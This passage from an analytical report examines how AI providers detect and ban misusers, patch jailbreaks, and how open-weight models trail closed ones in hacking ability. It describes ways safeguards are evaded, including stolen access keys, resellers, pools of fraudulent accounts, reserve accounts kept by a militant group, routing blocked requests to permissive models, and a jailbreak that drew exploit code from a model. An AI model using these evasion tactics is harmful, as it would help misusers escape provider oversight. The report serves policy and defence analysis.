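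| The French agency with 70 news sites | Not stated | Published at least 8,913 articles, which attracted few real readers |
| A researcher planning bird-flu experiments | Several weeks and thousands of messages | Got mostly clerical help, from Anthropic's weaker models |
| A weapons team in northern Yemen | Not stated | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |

Monitoring helps most when the harm unfolds slowly. In one breach, the ShinyHunters criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and a human reviewer would rarely act that fast. A later ban can still reduce the number of victims. If the hacktivist broke into the 14 targets at a steady pace over the month, a ban after one week would have limited the victims to about three.

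A biology project gives the provider more time to detect misuse, because much of the work happens in a laboratory over weeks or months. Anthropic still did not stop the bird-flu researcher until several weeks into the planning. It says its classifiers limited the help the researcher got by blocking this kind of work on its stronger models.

Some tools built through misuse keep working after the user is banned. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant interrupted the design work but not the platform's use. The Yemeni team had also built simulation tools that work offline.

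All these reports come from a provider that chooses what to publish, and Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases. The cases show that monitoring sometimes works, but a detection rate can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many misusers Anthropic missed.

### Stolen keys, resellers and fake accounts

Bans work poorly when the attacker uses someone else's account. An access key is a code that lets software use a model at a customer's expense. The hacktivist used stolen keys, so the requests were mixed in with those of the rightful owners, who would have been suspected first. Criminals now steal such keys to sell as well as to use.

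Resellers also hide their customers. One account Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated people, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. DW cites two researchers, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who saw extremists use a similar but cheaper arrangement, sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

The largest documented evasion of bans was for distillation, not weapons. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

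In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

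If these allegations, which come from a competitor, are roughly right, the fraudulent accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, and the operators sent about 640,000 a day. At that pace they could have run Davies and colleagues' search in little more than a day. But the accounts would not have lasted as long, because a jailbreak search would be flagged constantly, while requests for programming help look ordinary. If half of the queries were blocked and each block carried a 1% chance of a ban, an account would survive about 200 queries on average, and the search would use up 13% to 16% of the 25,000 accounts.

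A large organisation could therefore keep operating despite bans that would stop most individuals. The operators weren't asking Claude for weapons advice, so their 28.8 million exchanges do not show that anyone could get the same volume of it.

Smaller operators also return after being banned. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days, and later changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

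When an operation uses several providers, each sees only part of the work. One network of fake dating apps, designed to defraud its users, used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for the rest. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies, which could then look for the network's accounts on their own services.

### Violent users who were not stopped

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reported that the chats described gun violence, that staff argued about whether to contact the police, and that eight people died in the shooting. Reviewers banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a police referral at the time.

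OpenAI's monitoring detected the shooter's account, but the company did not refer it to the police. Banning the account did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it learned of the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for police referrals, partly because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the first account today.

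Nobody can say whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The closed service offered a chance that OpenAI did not take, whereas no company would have had a warning to act on if the shooter had used an open-weight model on their own computer. OpenAI's decision is now being disputed in court. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* lists 37 claims, and British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in September 2026. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history. Without it, outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

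Boko Haram, the jihadist group whose members taught each other to jailbreak models, kept accounts in reserve so that members could switch when a provider blocked one or using it became risky. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members in Nigeria, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises what they told her. Both of the group's main factions had specialist units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts abroad. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

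Juelich's interviewees said AI advice had made the group's bombs more powerful and its attacks better coordinated, but she did not measure by how much. Her evidence is also about earlier safeguards. Foreign operatives trained one faction between 2023 and 2025, and she did not assess whether the same methods would work against the latest models.

Interviews with former members can't show how many accounts the providers closed or whether the providers reported any to the authorities. The interviews do suggest that bans were a nuisance an organised group could plan for. The group also restricted access, so ordinary fighters had to pass questions up to commanders or the specialist units. A few accounts may therefore have carried a whole faction's questions. A provider would then have less traffic to notice, but closing one of those accounts would interrupt many people's work.

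### Privacy, identity checks and missing logs

Honest users lose some privacy to monitoring, because the provider has to keep their conversations and staff may read them. Monitoring can also affect people who never chose the provider. Anthropic alleges that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. While investigating, Anthropic came across those customers' internal code and working passwords, as well as police surveillance data.

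A mistaken report to the police does more harm than a mistaken ban. If ten of 10,000 accounts flagged for violent talk belonged to future attackers, referring them all would send officers to 999 harmless people for every dangerous one. OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side of the litigation, says that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and that some wanted to call the police. Referring accounts only when several reviewers were worried would send officers to far fewer people, but might still have led OpenAI to report this account.

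Identity checks make banned accounts harder to replace. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. A dissident with good reason to stay anonymous could fail the same check. Criminals can also get around identity checks. One group that Anthropic investigated used automation to pass them at exchanges and marketplaces, and stored the verified accounts for later. A thief with a stolen access key may never face a check, because the key's owner has already passed it.

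Some business customers use services that keep no record of their conversations. A hospital or a law firm may need that, but it deprives investigators of evidence they rely on. The platform for life scientists used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic's classifier could still block requests as they arrived, but investigators had no stored conversations to review. They learned about the platform at least partly because its developers had also used Claude through ordinary accounts. After the May bans, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that keep no logs.

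## Does fast patching change the balance?

The scientists' platform kept its access to Claude after Anthropic's bans, but every request still went to a model that Anthropic controlled, so the company could change how the model answered without knowing who was asking. A provider has to find an attacker to ban them, but it only has to find the jailbreak to patch the model or its safeguards.

### What a patch changes

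A provider has three main ways to patch a closed model. It can add a rule, such as one that rejects messages containing a certain pattern of text, retrain a classifier on examples of the new jailbreak, or give the model itself more refusal training, which is the slowest option. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, point out that retraining a leading model is so expensive that its refusals often lag months behind the newest jailbreaks, while a provider can retrain a separate classifier much more often. Each kind of patch applies to everyone's next request, and no customer can decline it.

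An open-weight developer can add rules and classifiers only to its own hosted service. It can also publish weights with more refusal training, but an attacker has no reason to replace an old copy that works. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. Attackers can use that ownership to avoid patches, just as honest users can use it to avoid changes they don't want.

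A closed provider can also start with strict safeguards and relax them later. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber safeguards that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it plans to reduce the burden on honest users as it learns from real use. Anthropic has already relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose its level of caution before release.

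### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon soon found that they could prompt it to identify a number of software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes reports that reached US officials that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

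On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

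On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. As part of the settlement, Anthropic reportedly agreed to proactively look for security risks in the models and to work with the government on future releases, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

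Fable 5 was available for three days and then unavailable for almost three weeks. Switching it off meant the technique could work only during those three days. If Anthropic had left the model running until the new classifier was ready, the technique could have worked for about three weeks. But the shutdown also cut off honest customers.

Nobody could have recalled Fable 5 if Anthropic had published its weights on 9 June. The government could have ordered Anthropic and American hosting companies to stop distributing the files, but it could not have reached copies already abroad, which were the order's target. People were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about three million times a month, a rate that would have produced some 300,000 downloads in three days. Fable 5 probably needs far more hardware, so fewer people would have downloaded it, but one malicious user with a copy could have supplied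 others.

The same power hurt honest users in June. A company that had built its products on Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening through no fault of its own, whereas one running open weights would have been unaffected.

### Did the order respond to a real danger?

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. On 12 June, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It warned that recalling models over findings like this would halt new releases across the industry.

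Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon paper after Anthropic showed it to her, went further and said it didn't describe a jailbreak. She called it "Defense Oriented Prompting" (Ma 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

The administration considered the jailbreak dangerous and said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this kind of search for flaws, and the model behind them could turn known browser crashes into working exploits in most attempts.

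Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this technique added little, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It is weaker evidence about what others might have developed the technique into. The UK AI Security Institute had needed only about two days to extend a jailbreak of Fable 5 from single questions to longer tasks, so officials had some reason to worry that others could do the same. But the government published no evidence that anyone had, and Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account. Based on the public record, the recall looks out of proportion to the finding.

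If Anthropic's comparison is right, the patch did little for safety either, because the service sends requests blocked by the new classifier to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. The patch would matter more if it also stopped attackers from building on Amazon's technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has, but the 99% figure does not measure that.

The episode may also affect how quickly companies learn of future jailbreaks. Ma reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that AI developers might now keep more models in-house and be less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government.

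### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. After the episode, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria and uses the total to assign a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
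| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on one flaw | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

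Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a technique might produce expert-level attacks, but only for someone who has spent months learning to prompt the model.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score zero on capability gain, which puts it at level 0 whatever its other scores. An official who doubted Anthropic's tests would give it a higher level. The scale makes this a disagreement that testers could resolve by checking which other models can do the same work.

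The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for example, the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. The time needed for a fix therefore affects the level only through the assessors' judgement. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

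While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed four criteria of its own for grading jailbreaks. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain the method. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out itself. Depth would have separated Amazon's finding from a jailbreak that let Fable 5 run a whole attack. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce and grade reported jailbreaks, and to match their response to the grade, from a patch to identity checks to cutting off access.

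Who grades a jailbreak matters because developers have a motive to give low grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that acknowledging a universal jailbreak damages a company's reputation, since developers like to advertise how well their models withstood testing. They support Anthropic's scale but want an independent body to apply a shared standard.

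### How much of the time is a service exposed?

Faster patching reduces the share of time that a universal jailbreak works on a service. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak *T* days after each fix, and the provider takes *P* days to patch it. A universal jailbreak then works for a share *P*/(*T* + *P*) of the time. If a new jailbreak appears after 30 days and the patch takes 3, that is 3 days in every 33, or 9% of the time. If the patch takes 30 days, the share is 50%.

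| Time to patch | New jailbreak 1 day after each fix | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 3 days | 75% | 30% | 9% |
| 14 days | 93% | 67% | 32% |
| 30 days | 97% | 81% | 50% |
| Never (downloaded weights) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the numbers in the table depend on assumed times. The last row describes a downloaded model whose safeguards someone has already removed, so nothing the developer does later can lower the 100%.

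How much fast patching helps depends as much on how quickly attackers find the next jailbreak as on how quickly the provider patches the last one. If criminals found jailbreaks as quickly as the government experts who tested GPT-5.6, a provider that patched in three days would be exposed most of the time. Criminals probably take longer, since few are likely to match experts who have the developer's help, but nobody has measured how long.

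A service that is exposed 9% of the time does not necessarily prevent 91% of the harm. In this example, someone who arrives on a random day and can use each new jailbreak as it appears would wait about two weeks on average. A person who has prepared 20 questions could ask them all on the first day of the next window. Patching hinders that person much less than someone who needs help every week for six months, such as a novice who keeps running into trouble in a laboratory.

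*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a study of how well defences adapt to new jailbreaks, makes the same distinction. Patching works well when each failure does little damage, because the provider can close the gap before much harm builds up. Patching alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm, since the provider can't take it back.

The model also includes only one jailbreak at a time. If five groups each independently had a working jailbreak 9% of the time, at least one group would have one about 38% of the time. That matters if the groups share their methods; otherwise, each group still has to wait for a working jailbreak of its own.

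### Jailbreaks that stay private

In the model, patch time starts when attackers first have the jailbreak, which may be long before the provider learns of it. If a jailbreak circulates for 27 days before anyone reports it and the provider fixes it three days later, the patch time is still 30 days.

A jailbreak that nobody reports can keep working however quickly the provider patches others. Suppose a provider patches every public jailbreak within three days, but a criminal group has found its own method and uses it sparingly. The provider would count the service as exposed 9% of the time, but the group could misuse the model at any time, just as it could misuse an altered open-weight copy. The jailbreak is still less useful than such a copy, because the group cannot share it widely without risking discovery, and a patch for another jailbreak may happen to disable it.

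The provider's logs are the main way to find private jailbreaks. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customers' Fable 5 data so that it can study and fix jailbreaks, and it concedes that the policy has real drawbacks with customers. Piet and colleagues tested an automated method for searching such logs. It separates the apparent jailbreak in a suspicious message from the harmful question, attaches it to other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. The method needs no earlier examples, and it caught some new kinds of attack that an ordinary classifier had missed. But the team set it to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless messages, which could mean up to 100,000 false alarms a day on a service with 10 million daily exchanges. They therefore suggest using it to alert analysts instead of retraining classifiers automatically.

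Other jailbreaks stay unfixed because the people who find them have no good way to report them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to do so as of August 2026. Both required researchers reporting weapons-related jailbreaks to sign non-disclosure agreements. These agreements do not clearly allow researchers to tell another company that the same jailbreak works on its model, so one provider might patch it while competitors remain exposed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers inform other companies, but it doesn't pay them.

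In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A provider that doesn't patch jailbreaks reported to it gives up much of the advantage of a closed model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that researchers with nowhere to report jailbreaks will publish or sell their methods.

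They want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell which row of the exposure table describes a real service.

Google has defended its lack of a reporting programme for jailbreaks by saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

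### Do patches stop the next variant?

A patch that stops only one exact wording would be of little use, since an attacker could change a few words. Peng and colleagues tested how well patches stop attacks that differ from the examples they were built from. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each, and retrained a classifier on the imitations. The success rate then fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for new variants the classifier had not seen.

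Suppose a patch cut a variant's success rate from 80% to 5%, a reduction of about that size. An attacker who wanted 20 answers would then need about 400 requests instead of 25, and the provider might notice the hundreds of blocked requests. Without the imitations, the retrained classifier still let through about 12% of attacks, compared with 1.3% with them.

The 2024 study used models that are now old. The researchers also chose the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep changing a method until it worked again. They warned that attackers who knew how the patching system worked might design attacks around it.

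Evidence from real users supports the same conclusion, at least for ordinary jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own judgements, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining worked because most jailbreaks were gradual modifications of earlier ones. It failed on completely new kinds of attack, because the classifier labelled them harmless and was then retrained on those labels. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier.

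The quickest documented patching comes from a system that the Chinese company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update the classifier it sells to businesses (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*). When staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them, retrain the classifier and test it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language that the example-writing models handled badly, after the system failed on it twice.

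The classifier also improved on three published jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Its scores rose from between 71 and 82 to between 92 and 97 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. But the system handles only single requests and single exchanges, while the jailbreaks that worry governments most involve long conversations and tasks. Some of the threats were also fairly mild, such as requests for help with gambling.

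Sangfor has a person start each update, because an attacker who could trigger updates at will might feed the system misleading examples. Fully automatic patching would be faster, but it would expose the system to this kind of attack.

A system also has to detect a threat before it can adapt to it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that leading classifiers stopped as few as 12% of attacks of kinds missing from their training data. Its own system, which treats unusual-looking messages as possible attacks and learns from them, needed a median of two updates to stop all such attacks. When Ming and colleagues tested *AdaptiveGuard* on their six new threats, it never reacted to two of them because the messages looked like ordinary text. The researchers were comparing a rival system with their own, but this weakness is plausible in a detector that looks for unusual messages.

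Rapid updating was still not standard practice in late 2026. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current defences are largely static and struggle to adapt to new jailbreaks in time, although it too proposes a replacement. The leading AI companies do not publish how often they retrain their classifiers.

After OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had reported in GPT-5.6, the institute's experts still expected to find similar ones. Davies describes attacks as growing more sophisticated as defences improve. According to CNAS, new jailbreaks remain possible because a classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from examples, and no set of examples defines that boundary perfectly.

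Old methods do stop working, however. Hall reported that far fewer of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 than on Claude Opus 4.7, although 0DIN did not finish testing Fable 5. If each patch also blocks similar jailbreaks, the next attacker has to find a more distinct method, and the time between a fix and the next jailbreak should grow. For a provider that can patch within a day, lengthening that time from one day to 30 would cut exposure from 50% to 3%. Patching even faster could then reduce exposure only slightly more.

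## Does the protection last when attackers can switch models?

A provider can patch its own model within days, but not a competitor's. Someone whom Claude refuses can try another closed service or download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. If the other model helps, Claude's safeguards have only moved the misuse elsewhere. This objection is harder to answer than the one about jailbreaks because it would hold even if nobody ever jailbroke the best-guarded model.

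In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI expects an attacker who is refused by one model to try others until they give up, attract the attention of security staff or find one with weak enough safeguards. FAR.AI concludes that everyone's security depends greatly on the least secure advanced model that attackers can reach. It needed only $58 to jailbreak Grok 4.5 but could not jailbreak Fable 5, so an attacker refused by Fable 5 need not search for long.

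The objection holds when another model is capable enough to do the harm, easy to reach and less guarded. Almost any model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so one firm's refusal protects nobody. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, so attackers can switch to it just as easily for any hacking it is able to do. The objection fails when the harm requires something that only the best closed models can do. It is also weaker if the attacker moves to another closed service, because that provider can still keep logs and close the account.

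### Protection as a gap

The protection a guarded model gives is *U* − *A*, where *U* is what the model could do without safeguards and *A* is what the best easily available alternative can do. Attackers would have *U* if the provider published the weights, but they have only *A* if it keeps the model closed and the safeguards hold. An attacker with a good jailbreak gets close to *U*, so the protection against that person is almost nothing until the provider patches the jailbreak.

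Suppose a new closed model can complete hacking tasks that would take a human expert 20 hours, and the length of task the best models can complete doubles every eight months, roughly the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025. An alternative model that trails by four months could then complete tasks of about 14 hours, and one that trails by ten months, about 8 hours. Safeguards on the new model keep attackers from using AI for longer tasks only until the alternative catches up.

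| Length of task the attacker needs | Wait if the alternative trails by 4 months | Wait if it trails by 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | None | None |
| 10 hours | None | 2 months |
| 15 hours | 3 weeks | Nearly 7 months |
| 20 hours | 4 months | 10 months |

The sceptics are right that safeguards on the new model, however strong, do nothing to prevent a 5-hour task (top row). At most, safeguards can delay a task by the alternative's lag (bottom row).

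The same lag keeps more ability out of reach when progress is faster. If task length doubled every four months, the model trailing by four months could complete only 10-hour tasks, and the one trailing by ten months only 3.5-hour tasks. Models' hacking ability has recently improved very fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every run they completed. That network has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plan a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months earlier, never solved it. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results describe *U*.

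### How far open models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most detailed public measurement of the gap. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest required at least ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step network attack. For each open model, it then looked for the closed model that had done about as well and compared their release dates.

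| Who measured | What they tested | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
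| CAISI (2026) | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so open models were catching up. The institute regards the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it comes from fewer simulations. A model may also stall there because it cannot keep to a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill. The staff did not tune the open models for the tests, so they probably underestimated slightly what those models can do. The institute measured the lag only for hacking and warns against assuming it is the same in biology.

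Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, but this newer figure probably doesn't reflect a longer lag than the institute's. They compared GLM-5.3 with the closed models of March and April and counted the months to October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag at release was 4 to 5 months, close to the institute's figure. After release, an open model's lag grows by a month every month until a better open model replaces it.

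Counting in months can also hide how much the models differ. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the open-weight model that Moonshot released in July. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before April. By that measure it was about three months behind. But on average it reached only step 17, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 exploit-building tasks, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most severe outcome. The strongest American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. The testers had disabled those models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the comparison is close to a direct measurement of *U* − *A*.

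An attacker who switches may also save money. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### What defenders can do with the time

The adaptation buffer is the delay before malicious users can cheaply get a dangerous capability. For hacking, these measurements put it at roughly four to seven months, provided the closed model's safeguards hold and nobody steals its weights.

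While attackers lack equally strong models, defenders can use the strongest ones to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues wrote at the end of September that open-weight models with similar abilities had arrived. A developer that publishes its weights on the first day cannot give defenders this head start. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 was a much shorter version of the same idea.

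A buffer helps more when defenders work faster. If they repair 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems every month, 41% are still vulnerable after four months and 11% after ten. If they repair only 5% a month, 81% are still vulnerable after four months and 60% after ten. An organisation that rarely installs updates therefore gains little from either delay.

In biology, a buffer of a few months might be long enough to improve screening or stockpile equipment, but it would not be long enough to develop a defence against a new pathogen.

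### Is the delay too short, or badly used?

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that defenders do not use the time well enough. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and their colleagues at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes some time before users receive them, and a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, and no provider's safeguards stopped the team. Preparation and earlier trials had cost more than $100,000, which a small-time criminal might not be able to afford. The team spent a similar amount trying to attack Google's Chrome and failed.

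The result complicates the case for giving defenders a head start. If defenders use the best closed models to find thousands of flaws, they also publish thousands of fixes, and attackers with a model several months older can study those fixes. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Both browsers now deliver updates weekly, but the team's fastest attack took 12 hours.

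Governments may also waste the time that closed models provide. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks these models' lead of about six months lets people prepare for dangerous AI, but that the public hates paying to prevent a disaster and accepts strict measures only after a first one. He finds this tolerable for hacking, since he expects governments to step in long before the damage becomes catastrophic.

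Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubted that the delay had prevented much harm. Some weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he wrote that if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that existing trends would have accelerated, with more attacks but no sudden change. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, largely stood by this view, but Lambert admitted to being nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious page.

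Lambert's prediction is testable, but a month or two without reported harm is a weak test, because victims often discover and report break-ins late. Limiting Mythos Preview to trusted defenders for months may also have prevented some harm.

Each new capability gets its own delay of four to seven months, which people overlook when they call the delay too short. As long as closed models keep their lead and their safeguards hold, attackers are always working with tools several months behind those of vetted defenders. Defenders lose this advantage if they do not get access or if the safeguards also block their ordinary work.

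### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, when OpenAI was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, it compared the model with available alternatives. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a practice system.

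The altered gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" risk level in the company's safety framework. Compared with open-weight models already available, the altered model might have increased biological abilities slightly, but it did not advance them substantially. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

The method suited the question, because anyone who downloads a model can do what the researchers did. The comparison with other open models is more relevant than the one with o3. Users could reach o3 only through OpenAI's safeguards, so o3's better performance does not show that attackers could already get the same help. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and a well-funded attacker might have trained the model further.

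That result covered one model in one month, and open-weight models have since become far more capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the state of the art. A developer repeating the 2025 test on such a model could no longer assume it would score below the danger level.

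The baseline for comparison has also risen. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, another open model of the same ability would add little hacking risk. Each time a competitor releases a dangerous open model, a developer can therefore pass the comparison with existing open models more easily.

### What follows for each side

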